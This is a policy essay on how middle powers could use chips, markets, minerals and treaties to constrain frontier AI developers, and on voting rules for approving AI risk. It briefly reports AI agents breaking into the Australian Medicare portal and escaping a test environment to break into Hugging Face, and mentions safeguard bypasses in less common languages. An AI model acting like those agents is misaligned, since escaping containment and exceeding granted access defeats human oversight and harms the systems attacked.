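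In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, the Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026) goes further and proposes halting sales of ASML machines to the United States until Europeans have access to the best American models. This threat is weaker than it sounds because most AI chips are made in Taiwan, on machines that ASML has already delivered. A ban on sales to America would mainly delay new American factories. To reduce the supply of AI chips, the Dutch would have to stop selling to Taiwan and South Korea or stop servicing the machines there. Washington could also retaliate by blocking exports of the light source for ASML's most advanced machines, which ASML makes in San Diego.

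Taiwan and South Korea could act faster, since an advanced chip takes only about four months to make. But even if they stopped supplying chips completely, AI development would slow rather than end. If developers' computing capacity doubles every year, a year without new chips would leave them with half the capacity they would otherwise have had, which is still enough to train models as large as today's. Both countries also rely on the United States for defence. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States. Either country seems very unlikely to give up that protection to slow down AI companies such as OpenAI.

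A supplier that restricts exports may also lose its leverage, because buyers look for other sources. In 2019, during a dispute about wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The South Korean government paid companies to develop domestic supplies and find other sources, and production continued. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. ASML's machines are much harder to replace, but the United States would have a strong reason to try to develop alternatives if its access were restricted.

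### Access to markets

A government can block a product much faster than it can cut off a company's supply of chips. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users made sexualised pictures of real people with it. Within days xAI restricted the feature, and both countries restored access within weeks. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California were pressing xAI at the same time, so the two blocks alone don't explain the change. The demand was also easy to meet, since nobody was asking xAI to train its next model differently.

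The EU can influence developers through its large market and its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. European rules often spread beyond Europe because companies follow them everywhere rather than pay to run two versions of a product. Scholars call this the *Brussels Effect*.

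Scholars disagree about whether this will happen with AI, and Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) set out both sides in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The argument against is that AI differs from data privacy. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with European privacy law and had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries, but with AI they can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europeans. The argument in favor is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market is expensive. Each argument seems right about a different kind of rule. Paperwork requirements will probably not spread beyond Europe. A requirement that changed how a company trained its model would protect people in Niger too, but the company would have much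 more reason to resist it.

An American company that resists foreign regulation can ask its government for help. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country over his role in European regulation of online platforms. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht expects that the same pressure will stop the EU from enforcing any AI rule that becomes a real burden.

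Market access also gives a government little influence over models that a company uses only internally. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal, and the AI that speeds up research on its successors may be too. A government can require a company to share information about such systems as a condition of selling other products there, but a company that expects to build superintelligence soon may care less about losing those sales.

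Most outside countries haven't passed the laws they would need to use this leverage. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, as they stood on 30 July 2026, looking at risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were legally binding. Three-quarters of the binding laws and rules didn't define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what it can do, so a regulator would usually have to wait until somebody misused the system. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to test their models, and almost none of the official testing bodies could act on what they found. Australia's planned regulator would be an exception if parliament passes the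 law.

### Sites, electricity and money

The United Arab Emirates is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI is a partner in the first part. State funds from the Emirates and Qatar have also invested in several American developers.

A host can switch off a data centre in minutes, but the American government decides whether the host gets the chips for it. A developer can also move its work to another site or build in a country with looser requirements. The Gulf states compete for these projects, and none appears to have made safety a condition. A host could most easily secure such a condition before signing the contract, while the developer still needs electricity and money. The condition could, for example, require the developer to give the host's experts access for testing,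 or to report any loss of control within three days.

Forethought suggests that middle powers use deals to host data centres to guarantee their access to frontier models. Companies might welcome this, because data centres abroad would strengthen their position against their own government. But those data centres could also make dangerous work harder to stop, if a company could move it to Abu Dhabi when the US government imposed a limit.

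### Minerals

Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt. In February 2025 it suspended exports to raise the price, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and chips contain very little, so chipmakers could easily outbid other buyers. South Africa's position in platinum is similar and has the same weakness.

Minerals have given China far more power. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Within weeks the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend a new export rule, and China postponed the controls for a year. China had this leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths. It also refines most of Congo's cobalt, so leverage of this kind belongs mainly to a country that is itself developing AI.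 Congo has more urgent uses for its own leverage. In December 2025 it offered American companies preferential access to its minerals while seeking help against rebels in the east.

### Diplomacy

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but wanted every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements. Leicht is more dismissive of such declarations, and doubts that the most powerful decision-makers had heard of an earlier call at the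 UN for "red lines" on AI.

Many governments sign declarations because doing so requires almost no sacrifice, and developers can ignore them for the same reason. Diplomacy can still get results when the request is small and the company is embarrassed. After the Medicare breach, Australia got OpenAI to apologize and promise to testify before a parliamentary committee, without cutting anything off.

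### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that work on AI safety, want middle powers to combine their leverage and use it to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They argue that a country acting alone can't win the race to build it or stop the race, so it is likely to ally itself with a superpower and hope for the best, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war on the way, and then respects an ally that can no longer resist it.

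If the chances of these four things are 60%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each given that the earlier ones have happened, the wager has only a 27% chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented, but a wager that depends on four fairly likely things can clearly still be unlikely to succeed. Washington's brief ban in June on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models also showed how an ally could lose access without warning.

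Any state could join the proposed coalition by accepting a system for checking that nobody is training dangerous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, describes one such system. People could keep using existing AI under it. Barnett, who helped draft it, explains that states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips. They would also restrict research that made dangerous models cheaper to train.

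The treaty would take effect when its members had at least 20% of the world's income and 20% of its people. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30% of the income but only 9% of the people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join. The EU and India together would narrowly meet both conditions. The population rule would give populous, poorer countries more influence over the treaty than they have over chips or capital.

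Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member carried on with dangerous research, all members would impose the same penalties together, so that it couldn't punish one of them alone. The response would become harsher as the research became more dangerous:

1. tighter export controls
2. sanctions on particular targets
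3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. This is the most dangerous part of the plan. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would say that training a model is one. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could also start the great-power war that the coalition is meant to prevent.

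Conjecture and ControlAI concede that timing is critical, because a government that thinks superintelligence is close might accept even total isolation for a few years. Leicht, who calls their paper "admirably honest" about what stopping superpowers would take, thinks the plan is politically impossible because it has no way to back out and any member could gain a great deal by defecting. The United States could offer a defector the best models, cheap chips and a defence agreement.

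MIRI's researchers answer a different objection, that countries outside the treaty would build superintelligence themselves. They argue that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. That seems right, but it makes which countries join more important than how many. A coalition of the EU and India would meet both thresholds and include ASML, but it would lack Taiwan's chip factories and South Korea's memory chips. The countries that would be most useful as members also have the most to fear from losing American protection.

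### How penalties can hold a coalition together

The economist William Nordhaus studied a similar problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each country would like others to cut emissions while it does nothing, so voluntary agreements tend to fall apart. In his model, 15 countries and regions decide whether to join a club whose members charge at least a minimum price for carbon and put a tariff on all imports from outsiders. Without the tariff, almost nobody joins. A tariff of only about 2% brings nearly everyone in when the carbon price is $25 a ton, but even a 10% tariff isn't enough to do so at $100 a ton.

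Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that exercises restraint loses 10 units and gets back only 5 units of the resulting benefit, so no country does it alone. Now suppose that each member of a club imposes a penalty of 1 unit on each outsider. A country that joins when there are already k members has a net loss of 5 units from restraint but avoids k units of penalties. If there are three members, it stays out. If there are six, it joins, which increases the penalty on the remaining outsiders, so they join too. Members then stay because the penalties for leaving would exceed what they would save. The club therefore needs a minimum size before it starts penalising outsiders. With only two members, it would annoy them without persuading any to join.

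AI differs from this model in how much countries stand to gain from it. Exports are about 11% of American GDP. If a coalition bought a quarter of them and charged a 10% tariff that American exporters had to absorb in full, the loss would be about 0.3% of GDP. In the IMF's high case, AI raises American output by 5.4% in ten years, and a government that expects AI to bring lasting military dominance would value it far more. Tariffs might still persuade a smaller country not to host dangerous training, but they wouldn't persuade the United States or China to stop.

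A chip embargo would hurt a developer more than a tariff would, but it would also hurt the coalition's members. South Korea, for example, would lose much of its export income by withholding memory chips, and would be tempted to cheat. A small tariff costs the importing country little and may even benefit it, so the threat to impose one is credible. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders don't retaliate, which he thought would require a change in trade law. Brookings expects the United States to respond to even a modest coalition of middle powers with conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors, or pressure through its alliances.

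This pressure may already have begun. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling 35 governments that joining Pax Silica ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. Brookings says the main target is China's new AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent coalition of middle powers. Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it sent the letter.

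If one superpower joined, the other would face penalties from most of the world economy and would no longer have to keep up with its main rival. That could be enough to make it stop, but getting the first superpower to join is the hardest step.

### The case for seeking access instead

Leicht argues that attempts to constrain developers from abroad fail and also do harm. In Leicht's view, regulation of this kind works best when officials agree on it before politicians are paying attention, and AI is now too prominent for that. Leicht adds that attempts to bind American companies with foreign law let opponents of AI safety in the United States describe it as a European import, and that governments in middle powers stop listening to safety campaigners who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause.

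The last point is persuasive, because governments rarely use their strongest leverage for other people's benefit. The damage to AI safety in America is harder to establish. Leicht wrote before the June cut-off and the September debates at the UN, and about eight in ten Americans now want AI kept under human control. Voters who already want stricter rules may not object if Europeans want them too.

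Leicht recommends that outside countries improve their defences against misuse and help their workers and companies adapt. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly advises middle powers to compete at using frontier AI well, not at building it. Countries can protect their hospitals and power grids better without any foreign government's agreement, and doing so would help no matter how developers behave. But these protections would do little against an AI system that had taken control of the world's armies and economies.

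Forethought's plan is for middle powers to secure access to American AI by making the United States need them. They would supply chips and diplomatic support, and in return get the same access as American customers, including for their armed forces. They would need a credible alternative, which in practice means being ready to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. If the United States seemed about to become dominant anyway, they would demand a slowdown, and then AI that would refuse to help the United States crush them. The plan might protect British or Japanese independence, but it could also speed up the AI race. A government that has traded its chips for access can no longer withhold them over safety, unless the deal includes safety conditions.

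Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment think a country's best strategy depends on how fast AI improves and on the size of the frontier premium, the best models' lead over cheap alternatives. They describe four possible futures. In "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast and the premium is large, a country's best hope of keeping access is to control something the Americans can't do without. A position at a bottleneck in the supply chain is valuable in nearly all four futures. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain, as one of four options.

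Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool what each cannot afford alone, such as large training runs, computing and testing, while each decides how to use the results. Governments would commit to buying from one another's companies for hospitals, railways and power grids. This would cost several hundred billion dollars, but the available public programmes amount to only tens of billions. Brookings also warns against using their positions in the supply chain to make threats, because that would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. Pooled testing seems the most useful part for safety, because it would give governments their own evidence about a model if the developer let them examine it.

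### What low-income countries can do

Niger has little leverage over OpenAI because it has no chip factories and few paying customers. Some poorer countries have more leverage because they could host training runs. Abungu and colleagues note that India had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, and that some countries supply workers who rate a model's answers during training. Rating work probably gives these countries less leverage now, because developers increasingly use other models and automatic tests to judge answers, and could hire raters in another country.

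Low-income countries have more influence when they act together. They can refuse to host training runs that other countries have banned, and the coalition's population threshold gives them something to bargain with. They can also copy one another's laws. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample. If African governments all required the same incident reports, a company could comply with one form, and being blocked in a dozen countries would embarrass it more than being blocked in one. The African Union could make such demands jointly, but its members also want more access to AI and would have to risk some of that access.

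### Which leverage lasts

Restricting the supply of chips is the only way outside countries could slow frontier development much, and it could work only if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands acted together. Threatening to withhold markets, sites or investment is better suited to getting developers to accept safety conditions or share information, because a company will accept a small burden to avoid a moderate loss. For example, a rule requiring OpenAI to report incidents like the Medicare breach within three days would burden it very little, so a government could back the rule with a threat small enough to carry out.

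Leverage over chips will weaken as researchers learn to train models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 at the slowest rate, 100 at a tenfold annual improvement, and less than one at the fastest rate. No inspector could find every group of 100 chips. ASML's monopoly might last much longer than three years, since new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, but it would give less leverage if dangerous AI could run on chips that people already owned.

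Other kinds of leverage may also shrink. New American chip factories would reduce dependence on Taiwan, and developers will need Gulf money less if their profits grow. The leverage from market access could grow or shrink. As Europeans use AI more, they become more valuable customers, but their governments also find it harder to cut off access to it.

Outside countries have a reason to start tracking AI chips before they agree on any limit. Barnett thinks governments could keep the option of restraining AI development at fairly low cost if they act soon, and that tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could begin with a shared register of where new AI chips go. The United States might support the register, since it wants to know which chips end up in China.

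## How outside countries' preferences could be given weight

If outside countries used their leverage to win a formal say in how much risk developers may take, they would still disagree with one another, so governments would need a rule for combining many countries' risk limits into one decision. Different rules can produce very different decisions from the same limits.

### One decision for five countries

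In an imaginary world of five countries, A and B develop frontier AI and have roughly the same shares of the world's population as the United States and China. The limits in this example are invented.

| Country | Share of population | Highest risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A (developer) | 4% | 5% |
| B (developer) | 18% | 3% |
| C | 18% | 2% |
| D | 20% | 1% |
| E | 40% | 0.5% |

Each country votes for a project if the risk is no higher than its limit. A, B and C would support a project with a 2% risk. They are three of the five states but have only 40% of the people. At a 1% risk, D would join them, making four states with 60% of the people.

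| Rule | Permits a 2% risk? | Permits a 1% risk? | Highest risk permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Yes | Yes | 5% |
| Both developers must agree | Yes | Yes | 3% |
| One state, one vote | Yes | Yes | 2% |
| Votes by population | No | Yes | 1% |
| Majority of states and of people | No | Yes | 1% |
| Any country may veto | No | No | 0.5% |

### What each rule gets wrong

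If each developer decides alone, A can impose a 5% risk on the 96% of people whose governments reject it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that deciding alone is a problem even among well-meaning actors who want the same things, because their estimates of the danger will differ and the most optimistic actor will go ahead. Requiring both A and B to agree reduces this problem but still leaves out 78% of the people.

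Giving each state one vote treats Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as the equal of India. The 97 smallest UN members form a majority but have only about 4% of the world's people. Weighting votes by population would correct this, but it would let a government cast votes for people who disagree with it or never elected it. It would also give China about four times as many votes as the United States, which the US government would be unlikely to accept.

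A double majority, of states and of people, prevents many small countries from outvoting a few large ones, and the reverse. The European Union uses a version of this for most of its laws, which need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population. Under a 65% requirement, the five countries could not approve even a 1% risk, because E could block it alone. The EU prevents a single country from blocking a law by requiring at least four governments to oppose it.

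The result of a double majority also depends on what happens if the vote fails. The table assumes that a project needs approval. If development is allowed until countries vote to forbid it, D and E can't stop the project that carries a 2% risk, because they have most of the people but only two of the five states. This matters even more under unanimity. E sets the limit at 0.5% if everyone has to agree to start a project, while A sets it at 5% if everyone has to agree to stop one.

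A veto for the most cautious country protects every country from risks it rejects, but it also gives countries a reason to lie about how much risk they would accept. Suppose a project with a 0.4% risk would be worth 100 units to the other four countries and one unit to E, after allowing for the danger. E would gain from approving it. But E could claim that it would accept a risk of at most 0.1% and demand 50 units for its vote. Nobody could prove otherwise, since hardly any government has asked its people how much risk they would accept. Something similar may have happened in the EU in December 2023, when the European Commission released about €10 billion in frozen funds to Hungary the day before a summit at which Hungary was threatening to veto membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection.

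Majority voting makes such bluffs much less useful. If votes are weighted by population, the other four countries have 60% of the votes and can go ahead without E. If each state has one vote, the limit stays at 2% even if E claims to accept no risk. An average of the five limits would be easier to manipulate. The average of their true limits is 2.3%, but A could raise it to 5.3% by claiming to accept a 20% risk, so a country can gain by overstating the risk it accepts as well as by understating it.

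Majorities can still be bought. If A and B want to run a 3% risk under a one-state, one-vote rule, they only need to buy C's vote. Critics have accused Japan of using aid to win small countries' votes in the International Whaling Commission, an accusation Japan has denied.

All these rules also require the countries to agree on how large the risk is. If A's scientists estimate it at 0.4% and E's at 4%, the two governments will vote differently even if they have the same limit.

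### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could produce a shared estimate, and governments could discuss it in a separate UN forum, but neither body can decide anything. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote. By February 2026 the United States had turned against both bodies, and it demanded a vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Washington radio station WTOP (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

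The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they are to write one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus shorter briefs. The resolution excludes military AI, so the panel can't study one of the main routes to catastrophe, a war between great powers.

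The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A country with a limit of 1% can't use that warning to decide how to vote. The co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

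The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), examines an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It concludes that stopping those agents is no assurance that people will keep control of more capable ones. A later brief found that users can bypass models' safety protections more easily in some less common languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A company that tests its models mainly in English could easily miss this weakness.

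The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first session, in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent only working-level officials. The main result was a summary by the two chairs, which emphasises skills, computing and access for developing countries. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

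The resolution provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Its chairs will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, and the General Assembly may then decide whether to continue either body. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, doubts that the AI companies' recent calls for a slower pace will change anything material at the UN in the short run. He says governments will have to wait until 2027 or 2028 to review the bodies and perhaps give them "more teeth". António Guterres, who championed both, is also stepping down as secretary-general, at what *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) calls a critical moment for global AI governance.

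The General Assembly gives each state one vote, but it can't order any state to limit AI, so in practice each developer still decides alone. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. In the five-country example, a council in which A and B had vetoes could forbid only risks above 5%. In September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, where the American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation).

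### Who would govern under MIRI's draft agreement

Some proposals for a treaty on superintelligence don't specify how member countries would vote. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), by the head of ControlAI, calls for the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then join other countries in deterring anyone else from building it, but does not explain how those countries would make decisions. MIRI's draft agreement, which would halt dangerous AI development, is much more specific.

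Scher and colleagues would give control to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council would set policy and the budget, appoint the head of a technical body, and be able to veto that body's decisions. It could act only if both members agreed. It could add members, probably countries with great power or particular leverage over AI, but it wouldn't have to.

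The draft bans the largest training runs from the start, so either power could keep the ban in place by refusing to relax it. In the five-country example, A and B would both agree to resume once the risk fell to 3%, even though C, D and E would still refuse. Either power could also block a tighter limit. The head of the technical body could lower the permitted size of training runs immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it.

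Other signatories would have no vote on the council. It could invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, they could also:

- send staff to the division that decides which research to restrict
- request inspections at short notice
- attend a review conference every three years
- leave after giving 12 months' notice

Their obligations would be much heavier. A medium-sized training run in India would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre. If another country accused India of breaking the rules, the council would judge the dispute. India would not contribute to the regular budget, which the council's members would fund, but it also could not amend the agreement.

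MIRI compares the Executive Council in its draft to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the resemblance is slight. The IAEA board has 35 members, most of them elected by the agency's member states, and none has a veto. The draft's rule on inspections is also weaker than its model, the treaty banning chemical weapons. Under that treaty, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council has to approve the inspection, so either power could apparently stop other signatories from inspecting its data centres.

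### Two nuclear treaties

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but sets no deadline for the five that had tested one before 1967 to give theirs up. Those five promise only to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and each of them can block an amendment. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to about 12,000, mostly because of separate agreements between Washington and Moscow.

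Even so, the treaty has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own weapons, and North Korea left. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected in the 1960s.

Governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a UN conference where each state had one vote, and 122 of them adopted it in July 2017. It bans the weapons for every member equally. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks or has joined, and the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join. More than 70 countries have joined, almost all of which had no nuclear weapons to give up. Supporters hope the treaty will make the weapons shameful, and some pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that make them, but no country has given up a warhead because of it.

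An AI agreement like the prohibition treaty would have C, D and E adopt a limit of 1% while A and B ignored it. An agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty would stop C, D and E from building frontier AI while A and B kept building it, which would do very little for safety if A and B were the main source of danger. MIRI's draft gives the two main powers special rights, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but it also applies the ban to them. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) emphasises this difference.

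### Speed and consent

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is more flexible if few countries have to approve changes. If somebody discovered a much cheaper way to train dangerous models, two governments could respond within days, while nearly two hundred might argue for years. The UN's scientific panel produced its first report 21 months after the UN decided to create it.

But even two governments negotiating alone may not reach an initial agreement quickly. The 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent talks, as Scher and colleagues mention. The conference that wrote the nuclear ban met for about four weeks, probably because the countries with the most to lose had stayed away. So a small council would mainly speed up decisions made after the main powers had agreed.

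*The Coalition* defends the agreement differently, by comparing it to wartime alliances in which rivals set aside their quarrels to defeat a common enemy. This comparison also shows why outside countries might be wary. The main Allies of the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council in 1945, and they still have them. A council created for an emergency could likewise remain in charge long afterwards.

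The main objection to a council of two is that it would depend on countries that had no vote. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to let the new body monitor their chip industries, and Taiwan, which could not easily sign, would have to accept inspections. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the gap between countries that build frontier AI and those that mainly use it can leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers. If other governments see the rules as a way to protect the American and Chinese lead, they have less reason to report a hidden data centre.

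The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, which is good evidence that countries will accept unequal rules if they get something in return. But resentment of that inequality has made the rules harder to tighten. Brazil has refused to sign the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, and said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. AI rules would probably need tightening much more often than nuclear ones, because the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

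Speed matters mostly when a limit has to become stricter, since waiting a few more months to relax one is rarely a catastrophe. The two main powers could keep the right to tighten limits quickly, while relaxing them would also require a majority of the member states and of their people. In the five-country example, this rule would keep the ban in place until the risk fell to 1%, instead of 3%. At that point C or D could still demand a payment for its vote, because without it the countries in favour of lifting the ban would have less than half the people. Neither could do so once the risk fell to 0.5%, because E would then vote to lift the ban too. Washington and Beijing would dislike giving up the power to resume development whenever they both wanted to. But they would need access to other countries' chip factories and data centres to enforce any ban, and those countries could ask for this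 rule in return.
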